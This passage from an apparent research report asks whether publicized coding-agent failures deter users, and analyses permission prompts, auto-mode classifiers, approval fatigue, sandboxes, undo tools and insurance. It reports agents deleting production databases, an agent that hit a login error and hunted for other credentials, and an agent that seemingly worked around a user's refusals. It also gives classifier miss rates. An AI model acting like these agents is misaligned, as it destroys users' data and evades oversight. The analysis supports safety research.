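None of these records contains a lasting fall in autonomy after a well-known failure, but they cover some failures much better than others.

| Failure | When the public learned of it | Records of the following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | July 2025 | Anthropic's series on turn length starts only in late September |
| Kiro | February 2026 | Interruptions steady, share of agent-written code rising |
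| DataTalks.Club | After the deletion on February 26, 2026 | Interruptions steady, share of agent-written code rising |
| PocketOS | Late April 2026 | Interruptions steady, Codex running time and standing permissions rising |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Summer 2026 | Interruptions steady until September, but a new Claude Code default on August 14 makes later settings hard to compare |

The best-known finding, that the longest turns nearly doubled in length, is weak evidence that users ignored these failures, because the increase began two months after the Replit deletion and ended before the public knew about Kiro. The later decline, which began in mid-January, does not coincide with any of the failures in the table.

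The months after the PocketOS incident are more informative. Assuming constant growth, about 42% of users had a standing permission when the database disappeared, compared with 49.5% in June. Crane's post reached millions of people but evidently did not stop the growth. Anthropic gives only the growth rate and the June figure, so a dip of a week or two would not be visible.

Several of these measures would also be slow to show caution. A standing rule remains in a user's settings until someone deletes it, so a frightened user who only stops adding rules still counts towards the 49.5%. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, but users stay in that group even if they later change their minds. Johnston and colleagues exclude accounts on days when they are inactive, so a person who gives up Codex after a scare disappears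 from the figures instead of lowering them. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode could fall quickly, but Anthropic has published it for only one month.

The total can also grow while some users pull back. Suppose that over five weeks, 60 of 1,000 users add a standing rule and ten others delete theirs because of a news story. The share of users with a rule would still rise by 5 percentage points. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. Their answers do not show whether a public failure had influenced either group.

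Finally, nobody knows how fast autonomy would have grown without the failures, so the published figures could show continued growth even if the failures made users more cautious.

### A study that could detect deterrence

An interrupted time series compares what happens after an event with the trend that came before it. For a failure that becomes public in week *T*, a researcher could fit this equation to the share of sessions that start in bypass mode in each week *t*:

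share = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*

*D* is 0 before week *T* and 1 from then on. The starting level is *a*, the weekly growth before the failure is *b*, the sudden change in level is *c*, and the change in the growth rate is *d*. If people were briefly frightened and then went back to their old habits, *c* would be negative and *d* positive until the share returned to its old path. If the failure changed nothing, both would be close to zero.

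A break in the trend does not prove that the event caused the break. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) applies the method to new software packages around December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Annual growth fell by 14 percentage points on the main site for Python packages but rose by 41.6 points on the one for Ruby, another programming language. A researcher who looked at only one site could have drawn a misleading conclusion about ChatGPT's effect on software.

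The study therefore needs a comparison group. For PocketOS, it could compare Railway's customers, who were especially likely to hear of the deletion, with similar developers on other cloud services. Suppose the bypass share rises from 25% to 26% among Railway's customers and from 25% to 29% among the others. Both groups became less cautious, but the failure may have reduced the increase among Railway's customers by 3 percentage points.

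This estimate would be credible only if the two groups had followed similar trends before April. People who follow news about agents may also be increasing the autonomy they grant fastest, which would hide a deterrent effect. Many developers on other services would have seen Crane's post too, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Railway also made volume deletions recoverable within a week, so its customers might have reacted to the new safeguard as well as to the news.

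The study should also count people who stop using agents, and it should compare users of the same model, because a new model can itself change how long agents run. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns spiked above 150 minutes when users first adopted a new Claude model in the spring of 2026, then settled near 90 by late April. A researcher who ignored the model could mistake the end of that spike for a reaction to the PocketOS failure. Running the same analysis on weeks without a publicized failure would show how often the method produces false positives.

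No published study appears to have used this design for a publicized agent failure. The closest precedent is *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), which tracks open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and finds no clear increase in bug fixes. Because projects adopt AI at different times, the effect of adoption is easier to separate from other events in the same month. A viral post reaches everyone at once, so a study of its effect would depend more on the comparison group.

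Researchers outside the companies could run a limited test of whether developers became more cautious after the Replit deletion in July 2025. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 public coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. The logs contain users' messages, agents' replies and the tools agents used, so researchers could check whether developers set more limits or objected more often after the deletion. But the logs would show changes in permission settings only indirectly, and developers who stopped using agents in response would leave no later sessions to study.

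## Permission prompts, bypass modes and the choice of default

A user who never opens an agent's settings gives it whatever autonomy the vendor has chosen. By changing that default, a vendor can raise or lower autonomy for many people at once, including those who have never heard of an agent failing. Anthropic changed its default in August 2026, when it stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve actions one by one. It argued that many of them were approving requests out of habit.

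### What the main coding agents may do by default

Claude Code usually starts in auto mode, where it reads files and edits the project's own files without any check, while a second model, the classifier, reviews most other actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code switches to manual prompts. Sessions still start with manual prompts if an administrator has turned auto mode off or the chosen model doesn't support it.

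Codex relies mainly on a sandbox to limit what it can do, while GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, relies mainly on the user to approve its actions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works by default in a sandbox without network access. It can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but must ask before it changes anything outside the folder or uses the internet. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, Copilot needs confirmation for any action that the user's settings don't already allow, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

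| Agent | Goes ahead without asking | Needs the user's approval | What the least restrictive mode removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading files, editing project files, and other actions the classifier allows | Few actions, unless the classifier keeps blocking the agent | The classifier's review and nearly all prompts |
| Codex | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder, offline | Editing outside the folder or using the internet | The sandbox and all approvals |
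| Copilot in VS Code | Actions the user's settings already allow | Everything else | All confirmations |

Suppose again that an agent fixing an online shop's checkout tries to delete a table from the live database. Copilot would stop and ask. If the database were on another machine, Codex would also have to ask, because it has no network access. Claude Code's classifier should block the deletion unless the developer had clearly asked for it. All three tools would allow the deletion in their least restrictive modes.

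### What it takes to switch the checks off

Codex lets developers turn off approvals and keep the sandbox. They can also remove both, but OpenAI labels this setting dangerous and recommends against it. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also removed a shortcut called "full-auto", so a developer who wants unattended runs must now set the sandbox and the approvals separately. According to OpenAI, full access doesn't appear in the ChatGPT desktop app's permissions menu until the user enables it in the settings.

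Anthropic has made bypass mode harder to enter in some ways. A project's own settings file can't turn it on, so downloading someone else's project doesn't switch off the prompts. But Anthropic has also added a setting, with the words "even more dangerously skip permissions" in its name, that removes one of the last prompts. That prompt protects folders such as the user's home folder from deletion.

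Employers can stop their staff from using bypass modes. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), administrators have been able to block bypass mode in Copilot for everyone on a company account since June 2026. Anthropic offers a similar control. An executive alarmed by the PocketOS deletion could have restricted every developer at the company with one setting. Counting the companies that did so after a well-known failure would give better evidence of caution than surveying executives.

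Users can also grant broad permissions without entering bypass mode. When Copilot's command-line version asks to delete one file, the user can approve that kind of command for the whole session. GitHub warns that the agent may then run any delete command, including one that erases everything in the folder.

### Approval fatigue

In a March 2026 test of Copilot in VS Code, the agent stopped for approval nine times during one small job and 13 times during another (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). Many of the stops were for routine steps such as checking a word count. Answering too many requests can cause approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

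Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It didn't explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have made more sensible requests. The users who still saw prompts may also have been a different group, because auto mode became available in March.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 permission requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they read the plans. But the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and people may choose it because they want a different feature or a simpler design. So the 39% is better evidence that users care what the agent builds than that they would notice a dangerous command.

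### How practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Most respondents said that how careful they were depended on what the agent asked to do. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, while 69% were less willing to let the agent delete files. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. In addition, 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full control of the machine.

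The interviews show how such habits weaken. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another thought that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the generated code and shipped it once it worked.

One interviewee said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious, which is rare direct evidence that other people's failures deter users. But they found it exhausting to review every request. When they refused several during one job, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and they suspected it had found a way around the refusals. For this person, caution meant doing more of a tiring task that might not work, whereas withdrawing a key would have taken effort only once.

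### Do people catch a dangerous command?

To test people's vigilance, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

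The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them caught the danger, which is enough to work out the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

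Human review like the testers' adds almost nothing to auto mode's classifier. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, six more than auto mode alone.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. At the rate in Visual Studio Magazine's second test, a user would reach 50 prompts after four small jobs. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester would see the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts might have been the ones who rushed.

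Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command. Others may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, which would make approval sensible. A developer working on a live customer database has more reason to check commands carefully, so the 13.6% probably underestimates, by an unknown amount, how careful people are with their own systems.

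The test was also easy for the classifier, because the planted command had nothing to do with the tester's work and so stood out. In the failures Anthropic had seen in its own use, the agent had usually gone too far while trying to help. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions of this kind, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

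Independent evidence supports the finding that people approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the agent's overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them, according to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*. When participants could set standing rules in advance, they mostly chose "ask", but being consulted did not protect them.

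### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

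These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions in each mode or the total number of sessions.

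Users also chose their own mode. Developers may have kept manual approval for delicate work on live systems, where errors do more damage, and used auto mode for safer projects, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The opposite bias is also possible, because auto mode sessions may run longer and give an agent more chances to do harm. The comparison is still useful because the sessions were real and the users had something to lose. The results make it less likely that auto mode is much worse than ordinary manual approval, but they don't establish that it cuts harm by more than half.

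Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and said he wanted to find productive ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

### The August default

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March as a preview that users had to turn on, it called the existing prompts "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. But the prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

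On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had set a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time message asking whether they wanted to switch. Large companies and developers who pay by use still had to opt in at first. By late September, a new version had made auto mode the default on every plan (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

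The change can be called a repair because the old check was not working. Anthropic designed the new one around failures it had logged, including an attempt to run migrations on a production database and a case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching for other keys. A month after Anthropic described the second case, an agent in Cursor did much the same thing, and PocketOS lost its data. By default, the classifier also blocks Terraform's destroy command, which deleted Grigorev's platform. Auto mode also suspends the very broad permission rules that many users had set up, so commands that used to run unchecked now go to the classifier.

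Anthropic does not mention Replit, DataTalks.Club or PocketOS in either account. The failures that led to this fix happened mostly inside the company, which also had a commercial reason to act. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although more productive developers may be more likely to choose it.

The change can also look like normalization. Users had stopped reading the requests, and Anthropic responded by removing most of them. The new default also encourages longer unattended work, since auto mode prompts Claude to keep going without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic promotes it with the example of Nuro, a company whose research agents work overnight. In March, Anthropic had said auto mode was meant for people who were bypassing permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. Five months later it was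 the default for people who had never chosen to bypass permissions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but they now have to remember to do so.

The right description depends on how the user behaved before. The figures below assume that agents attempt 100 dangerous commands and that auto mode misses the same share of them as it did in the tester study.

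| Earlier behavior | Dangerous commands that ran before | Dangerous commands that run in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Used bypass mode | 100 | 11 |
| Clicked through prompts, like the testers | 86 | 11 |
| Read every prompt and refused 95 in 100 (assumed) | 5 | 11 |

Auto mode is a large improvement for users who clicked through prompts. Their agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before these users were worse off. But for users who read prompts carefully, the number of dangerous commands that run more than doubles, or more than triples with the 17% miss rate from March.

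The new default automatically moved only people who had never chosen a setting and still saw prompts, some of whom read them. People who had made bypass mode their default had the most to gain, but they kept it unless they accepted the offer to switch. Their sessions are part of the quarter that started in bypass mode in June. Auto mode might still help over time by removing the annoyance that drives people to bypass mode, which is why the payroll company Gusto adopted it.

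About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could account for that figure. In March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal use. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless actions has a nearly 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

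### Asking less often

Other companies also let a model handle some approvals. Cursor has a reviewing model, and Codex users can send approval requests to a second agent. OpenAI defends this option partly by pointing to the drawbacks of stopping agents every few minutes. Posit, which makes data analysis software, already uses a classifier by default in its assistant, according to *Permissions & Trust*.

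Copilot's version, which became generally available in October, involves the user more. A model approves the requests it classifies as clearly safe and passes the rest to the user, whereas Claude Code's classifier usually blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to find another way. Users have to turn Copilot's version on, but administrators can make it the default for their company (GitHub, 2026).

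Having a model approve safe requests could reduce fatigue without taking people out of the decision. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and the model correctly approves 90 of the safe ones. The user then sees only ten requests, each ten times as likely to be dangerous. But users may come to assume the model has already dealt with anything serious. A study like Anthropic's could test this by planting a dangerous command among a few filtered prompts instead of many routine ones.

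## Checkpoints, undo and sandboxes: do safeguards invite more risk?

Even a good reviewing model lets some dangerous commands run, so users also need sandboxes to contain the damage and ways to undo it. Both should make it safer to leave an agent alone, but users who feel protected may do so more often, or give the agent access to more valuable things, and end up no safer than before. Taking more risk because one feels protected is called risk compensation.

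### What each safeguard covers

Claude Code's checkpoints miss changes made through the command line and, according to Anthropic, usually also miss edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a job. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved files about 30 days after it last saved one. Anthropic advises using version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

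Version control has gaps too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that Git misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which often include sensitive or very large ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Zed, a code editor, bars its agent from writing to that folder. Zed's default sandbox also stops the agent's commands from writing outside the project or using the network.

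| What the agent does | Claude Code's checkpoint | Zed's default sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a project file with its editing tool | Restores the file | Allows it |
| Deletes a project file with a command | Does not restore it | Allows it |
| Deletes a file elsewhere on the computer with a command | Does not restore it | Blocks it |
| Runs a command that emails a customer | Cannot unsend it | Blocks it |
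| Runs a command that deletes a database at a cloud provider | Does not restore it | Blocks it |

The last two protections disappear once the user opens the sandbox to the network, which many jobs require. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking tests and software builds. Several agents then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also can't protect what the user puts inside it. If Crane had sandboxed his agent but left the same key in the project and allowed connections to Railway, the agent could still have deleted PocketOS's database.

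Stopping an agent can also cause a loss that nobody can undo. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history, so a security monitor ends the transaction. This protects the user's privacy, but the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that, before stopping, the system should let the user choose which loss to accept.

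### Damage to files, and a way to reverse it

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest described a weakness without showing harm. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Among reports that showed whether the damage was reversible, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of the data. People are more likely to report serious losses than trivial ones, so these figures don't show how often agents damage files or how much of that damage is permanent.

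In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Loosened controls also contributed to the harm. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the computer's real files. It works in three steps:

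1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone.
2. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies or discards them. The agent can't apply its own changes.

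Undo can't help once an agent has read a password, so by default YoloFS asks the user before a command opens anything in their home folder. The user can save the answer as a lasting rule. The rule applies to the file, so the agent can't get around it by using a different command.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS by giving Claude Code 11 ordinary jobs, such as running a formatting tool, in which a command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight jobs and accepted the changes as part of the job in the remaining three. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original.

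In those three cases, the original files were safe until the user applied the changes. A list of deleted files is probably easier to judge than a command, but a user in a hurry might approve it without reading. Zhong and colleagues did not test this with people. They also designed the 11 jobs to be destructive, so the results don't show how much damage YoloFS would prevent in ordinary work.

In 112 routine file tasks, a program stood in for the user and allowed every request. With YoloFS, Claude Code needed 0.4 responses per task and completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 0.9 responses and 98% without it. Codex, with its own sandbox, also needed 0.4 responses per task and completed every task. YoloFS lets an agent work with less supervision and no apparent harm to routine work, but the experiment could not show whether a person would use that freedom to take more risk.

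YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer. In Grigorev's case, it would have kept a copy of the Terraform state file that the agent replaced, but it could not have reversed the deletion of his platform at AWS. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the same approach may work for databases and cloud services.

### What drivers did with safer cars

The economist Sam Peltzman made risk compensation famous with his 1975 study of the American car safety standards of the 1960s. He argued that people in safer cars may give up some of the extra safety by driving more aggressively. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman concluded that the standards saved lives inside cars but that more deaths among other people, such as pedestrians, offset the gain.

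Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory in 1982, called risk homeostasis, in which people have a level of risk they are comfortable with and adjust their behavior to return to it. If Wilde was right, undo would not make agent users safer for long unless it also changed the level of risk they were comfortable with. Risk compensation does not require people to return to a set level of risk, and it may offset only part of a safeguard's benefit. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

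Later research on cars generally doesn't support a full offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about HIV prevention, says later research proved Peltzman's results wrong. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests of car safety policies found some offsetting behavior, but they used aggregate figures, which can't show whether the same drivers changed how they drove. Risk homeostasis has fared worse, and Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor acknowledge in *Risk homeostasis theory* that the version they studied had little empirical support.

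A study in Israel is more relevant to who takes the extra risk. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched speeding tickets issued in 2018 with records for 2.6 million cars. They examined systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. Car models with one of these systems had about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets than similar models without one. The link held only for models whose drivers were prone to other violations, measured by parking tickets.

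The study compared car models, so it can't show that anyone drove faster after getting a warning system. People who like to drive fast may also prefer cars with the latest equipment. Vertlib and colleagues describe the same dispute about airbags. One study found that drivers with airbags drove more aggressively, and another attributed this to the kind of people who chose airbags. Similarly, the people who install a sandbox for their agent could be those who already planned to take more risks.

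If the Israeli pattern reflects a change in behavior and applies to agents, undo could leave most users as careful as before while encouraging the few who already take the most risk to take more. Other people could also bear some of the added risk, as Peltzman feared pedestrians would. Undo mainly protects the user's own files, but extra unattended sessions can leak customers' data, which undo can't reverse.

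### How much extra use would cancel the benefit?

Suppose an agent makes a destructive error in one session in 1,000, and each error costs $20,000. The expected loss is $20 per session, or $200 a week for someone who runs ten unattended sessions. If undo recovers 80% of the losses, the expected loss falls to $4 per session. The user's expected weekly loss would then exceed $200 only if they ran more than 50 sessions a week.

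The break-even number of sessions is the old number divided by the share of losses that undo doesn't recover. If undo recovers only half the losses, the user breaks even at 20 sessions instead of 50. Someone who overestimates how much undo recovers could pass the break-even point without realizing it.

Running 30 sessions a week offsets only part of the benefit, because the expected loss is $120 and the user keeps half of the $160 that undo would have saved at ten sessions. Science Serving Society, a website about traffic safety, uses a scale on which −1 means that a safety measure had no effect and figures between −1 and 0 mean that it did less than expected. This user would score −0.5.

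Now suppose one session in 10,000 also leaks customer data, at a cost of $50,000. Undo recovers none of this loss, so leaks add $5 to the expected loss of every session, with or without undo.

| Unattended sessions a week | Undo | Expected weekly loss from deletions | Expected weekly loss from deletions and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | $200 | $250 |
| 10 | Yes | $40 | $90 |
| 27 | Yes | $108 | $243 |
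| 50 | Yes | $200 | $450 |

The leaks lower the break-even point from 50 sessions to just under 28. At 50 sessions, the user's risk from deletions would be the same as before they had undo, but their total risk would be nearly twice as high.

The user can lose the benefit without running more sessions. Undo saves $16 per session, but giving the agent access to the company's email would cancel that saving if it created a 1 in 1,000 chance per session of a $16,000 mistake. Checking the agent's work less carefully could also cancel it, if deletions became five times as common.

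An 80% recovery rate could also mean either that undo recovers four fifths of the data every time, or that it recovers everything four times out of five and nothing the fifth time. In the first case, a user running 50 sessions a week would lose $4,000 about once every 20 weeks. In the second, they would lose the full $20,000 about once every 100 weeks, as often as they did with ten sessions and no undo. The average loss is the same, but a small firm that couldn't survive losing $20,000 would be much safer with the first kind of undo.

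### Do agent users take more risk when they feel protected?

Nobody appears to have measured whether people give agents more freedom after they get undo or a sandbox. Bhatia and Neuman think that easy recovery could create moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else bears the consequences. Their main concern is the companies that build agents, which may let an agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wants if the system can quietly reverse its mistakes. They call this an untested hypothesis. They propose counting each reversal against the agent's record, so that a mistake still matters after the system has repaired the damage.

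The closest evidence comes from what users say they would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of the 107 respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% said the same when safeguards limited risky actions. Three of the 18 people interviewed said they paid less attention when working in such an environment. But one interviewee who used backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable was still wary of letting an agent delete files.

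Wu and colleagues found no link between autonomy and safeguards in practice. But when developers were asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 19% of their answers mentioned ways to limit or undo the damage from mistakes.

An experiment suggests that a different kind of safeguard can make people more careful. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a feature that warned people about risks in a chatbot's answers. When participants used chatbots without the warnings after the study, 26 said they checked answers more than before, 17 about as much and two less. Undo works differently, though, because it reduces the harm from ignoring a danger rather than drawing attention to it. The results are also self-reported.

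Usage records alone would not show whether safeguards lead users to take more risks, because some vendors offer safeguards and greater autonomy together. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that commands in its sandbox run automatically without network access, although users can still choose to approve every action. Docker, which sells sandboxes, tells developers in *YOLO Mode* (2026) that they can stop supervising every step once they have isolated the agent. It also advises them to use throwaway credentials and a disposable copy of the project. Developers who leave agents unattended more often after installing such a product may therefore only be using it as intended.

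### Extra use and false security

Using an agent more because of a safeguard can be sensible, even if total risk rises. Suppose a user runs 10 sessions a week without undo, each with an expected loss of $20, for a total of $200. Another 60 sessions, each worth $8 to the user, would not be worth running at that loss. Undo cuts the expected loss to $4 a session. If the user then runs all 70, the total expected loss rises to $280 a week, but the extra 60 sessions bring in $480 of value for $240 of expected loss. The user has good reason to run them, provided the losses don't fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

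Now suppose the user's checkpoints don't cover the commands run in the extra sessions. The user still thinks the expected loss per session is $4, but it is really $20. The 60 sessions therefore cost the user $720 a week more than they are worth. Both users respond to undo in the same way, but only one is right about what it protects. Replit's separation of test and live databases gave Lemkin a good reason to let its agent do more, but only on apps that used Replit's built-in database.

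A randomized test could distinguish warranted extra use of agents from use driven by a false sense of safety. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, offer a useful model. They told participants they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks that a helmet could not make safer, so the study measured a general feeling of safety separately from real protection.

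In a study of agents, researchers could back up every participant's work and randomly divide participants into three groups. The first would not know about the backups. The second would get an undo button and a message that their work was protected. The third would get the same button and a precise list of what it could not restore. If all three groups also used the same model and approval settings, differences in behavior would come from what participants knew about the protection and whether they could undo changes themselves.

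The researchers would then record how much freedom people gave their agents to edit files, which the button could reverse, and to do things it could not reverse, such as sending email or changing an outside database. If the second group gave agents more freedom only with files, undo would probably be encouraging reasonable extra use. If it also gave them more freedom with email, participants would be treating undo as protection it does not provide. The third group would show whether a clear explanation could correct that mistake.

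Comparing permission settings, stored keys and the number of unattended sessions would show more clearly than counting accidents whether undo leads people to take more risks. Suppose each group had 500 people who each ran ten sessions a week for 12 weeks. With one destructive error per 1,000 sessions, each group would have about 60 errors. If undo led people to take 20% more risk, the group with undo would have about 72, a difference that could easily occur by chance. Researchers could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, to see whether people with undo approved them more often.

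## Insurance: does the price of cover discourage risky autonomy?

Unlike undo and sandboxes, which limit the damage an agent does, insurance pays for the damage afterwards. In theory, it could also make users more careful. An insurer that pays for one customer's deleted database learns about the risk of similar setups and can raise premiums for every customer who has one, including those who dismissed the news as a stranger's carelessness.

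### How a premium could reward caution

A premium has to cover the insurer's expected claims, running costs and profit. Suppose two software firms could each lose $500,000 through an agent's error. One lets its agents change live systems without restriction, and the other has a person review such changes. Suppose also that 65% of each premium goes to expected claims.

| | Unrestricted agents | Reviewed production changes |
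|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected yearly loss | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Premium if the insurer can see the difference | About $15,400 | About $3,800 |
| Premium if it can't, with equal numbers of each firm | About $9,600 | About $9,600 |

The careful firm saves about $11,500 a year if the insurer can see how the firm works. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, 15 minutes of review on each of 250 working days costs $6,250, which the saving covers. Half an hour a day costs $12,500, about $1,000 more than the saving.

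If the insurer can't see permission settings, the reward for caution disappears. The careful firm also pays two and a half times what its own risk would justify, so it may cancel, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once all the careful firms have left, the insurer has to charge the rest $15,400 each.

Insurance can also cause moral hazard. A fully covered firm paying a flat premium could stop reviewing production changes, save the engineer's time and leave the insurer to pay for any accident. This resembles risk compensation, except that insurance, unlike a working safeguard, doesn't reduce the damage.

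Insurers can limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. With a $100,000 deductible, the firm that stops reviewing changes raises its own expected cost from $500 to $2,000 a year, so it still has some reason to be careful even if the insurer doesn't know the reviews have stopped. The Institute for Law & AI also lists safety standards as a condition of cover, audits, lower premiums for safer practices, and refusing claims.

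Charging more after a claim works poorly when accidents are rare. In this example, about 90% of firms with unrestricted agents would get through five years without a loss, as would about 98% of careful firms. An insurer that started with even odds on which kind of firm it was covering would still see a 48% chance that the firm was careless after five years without a loss. To reward caution, the insurer has to look at how the firm uses agents.

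### What general insurers are excluding

Most policies that might pay for an agent's error do not mention AI, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it has an interest in showing that older policies are inadequate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, most of this risk has no separate price, so few customers can be paying more for riskier agents.

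General insurers have begun to remove this silent cover. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One of them, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any system that is trained on data and can create text, images or code, so it would include a coding agent.

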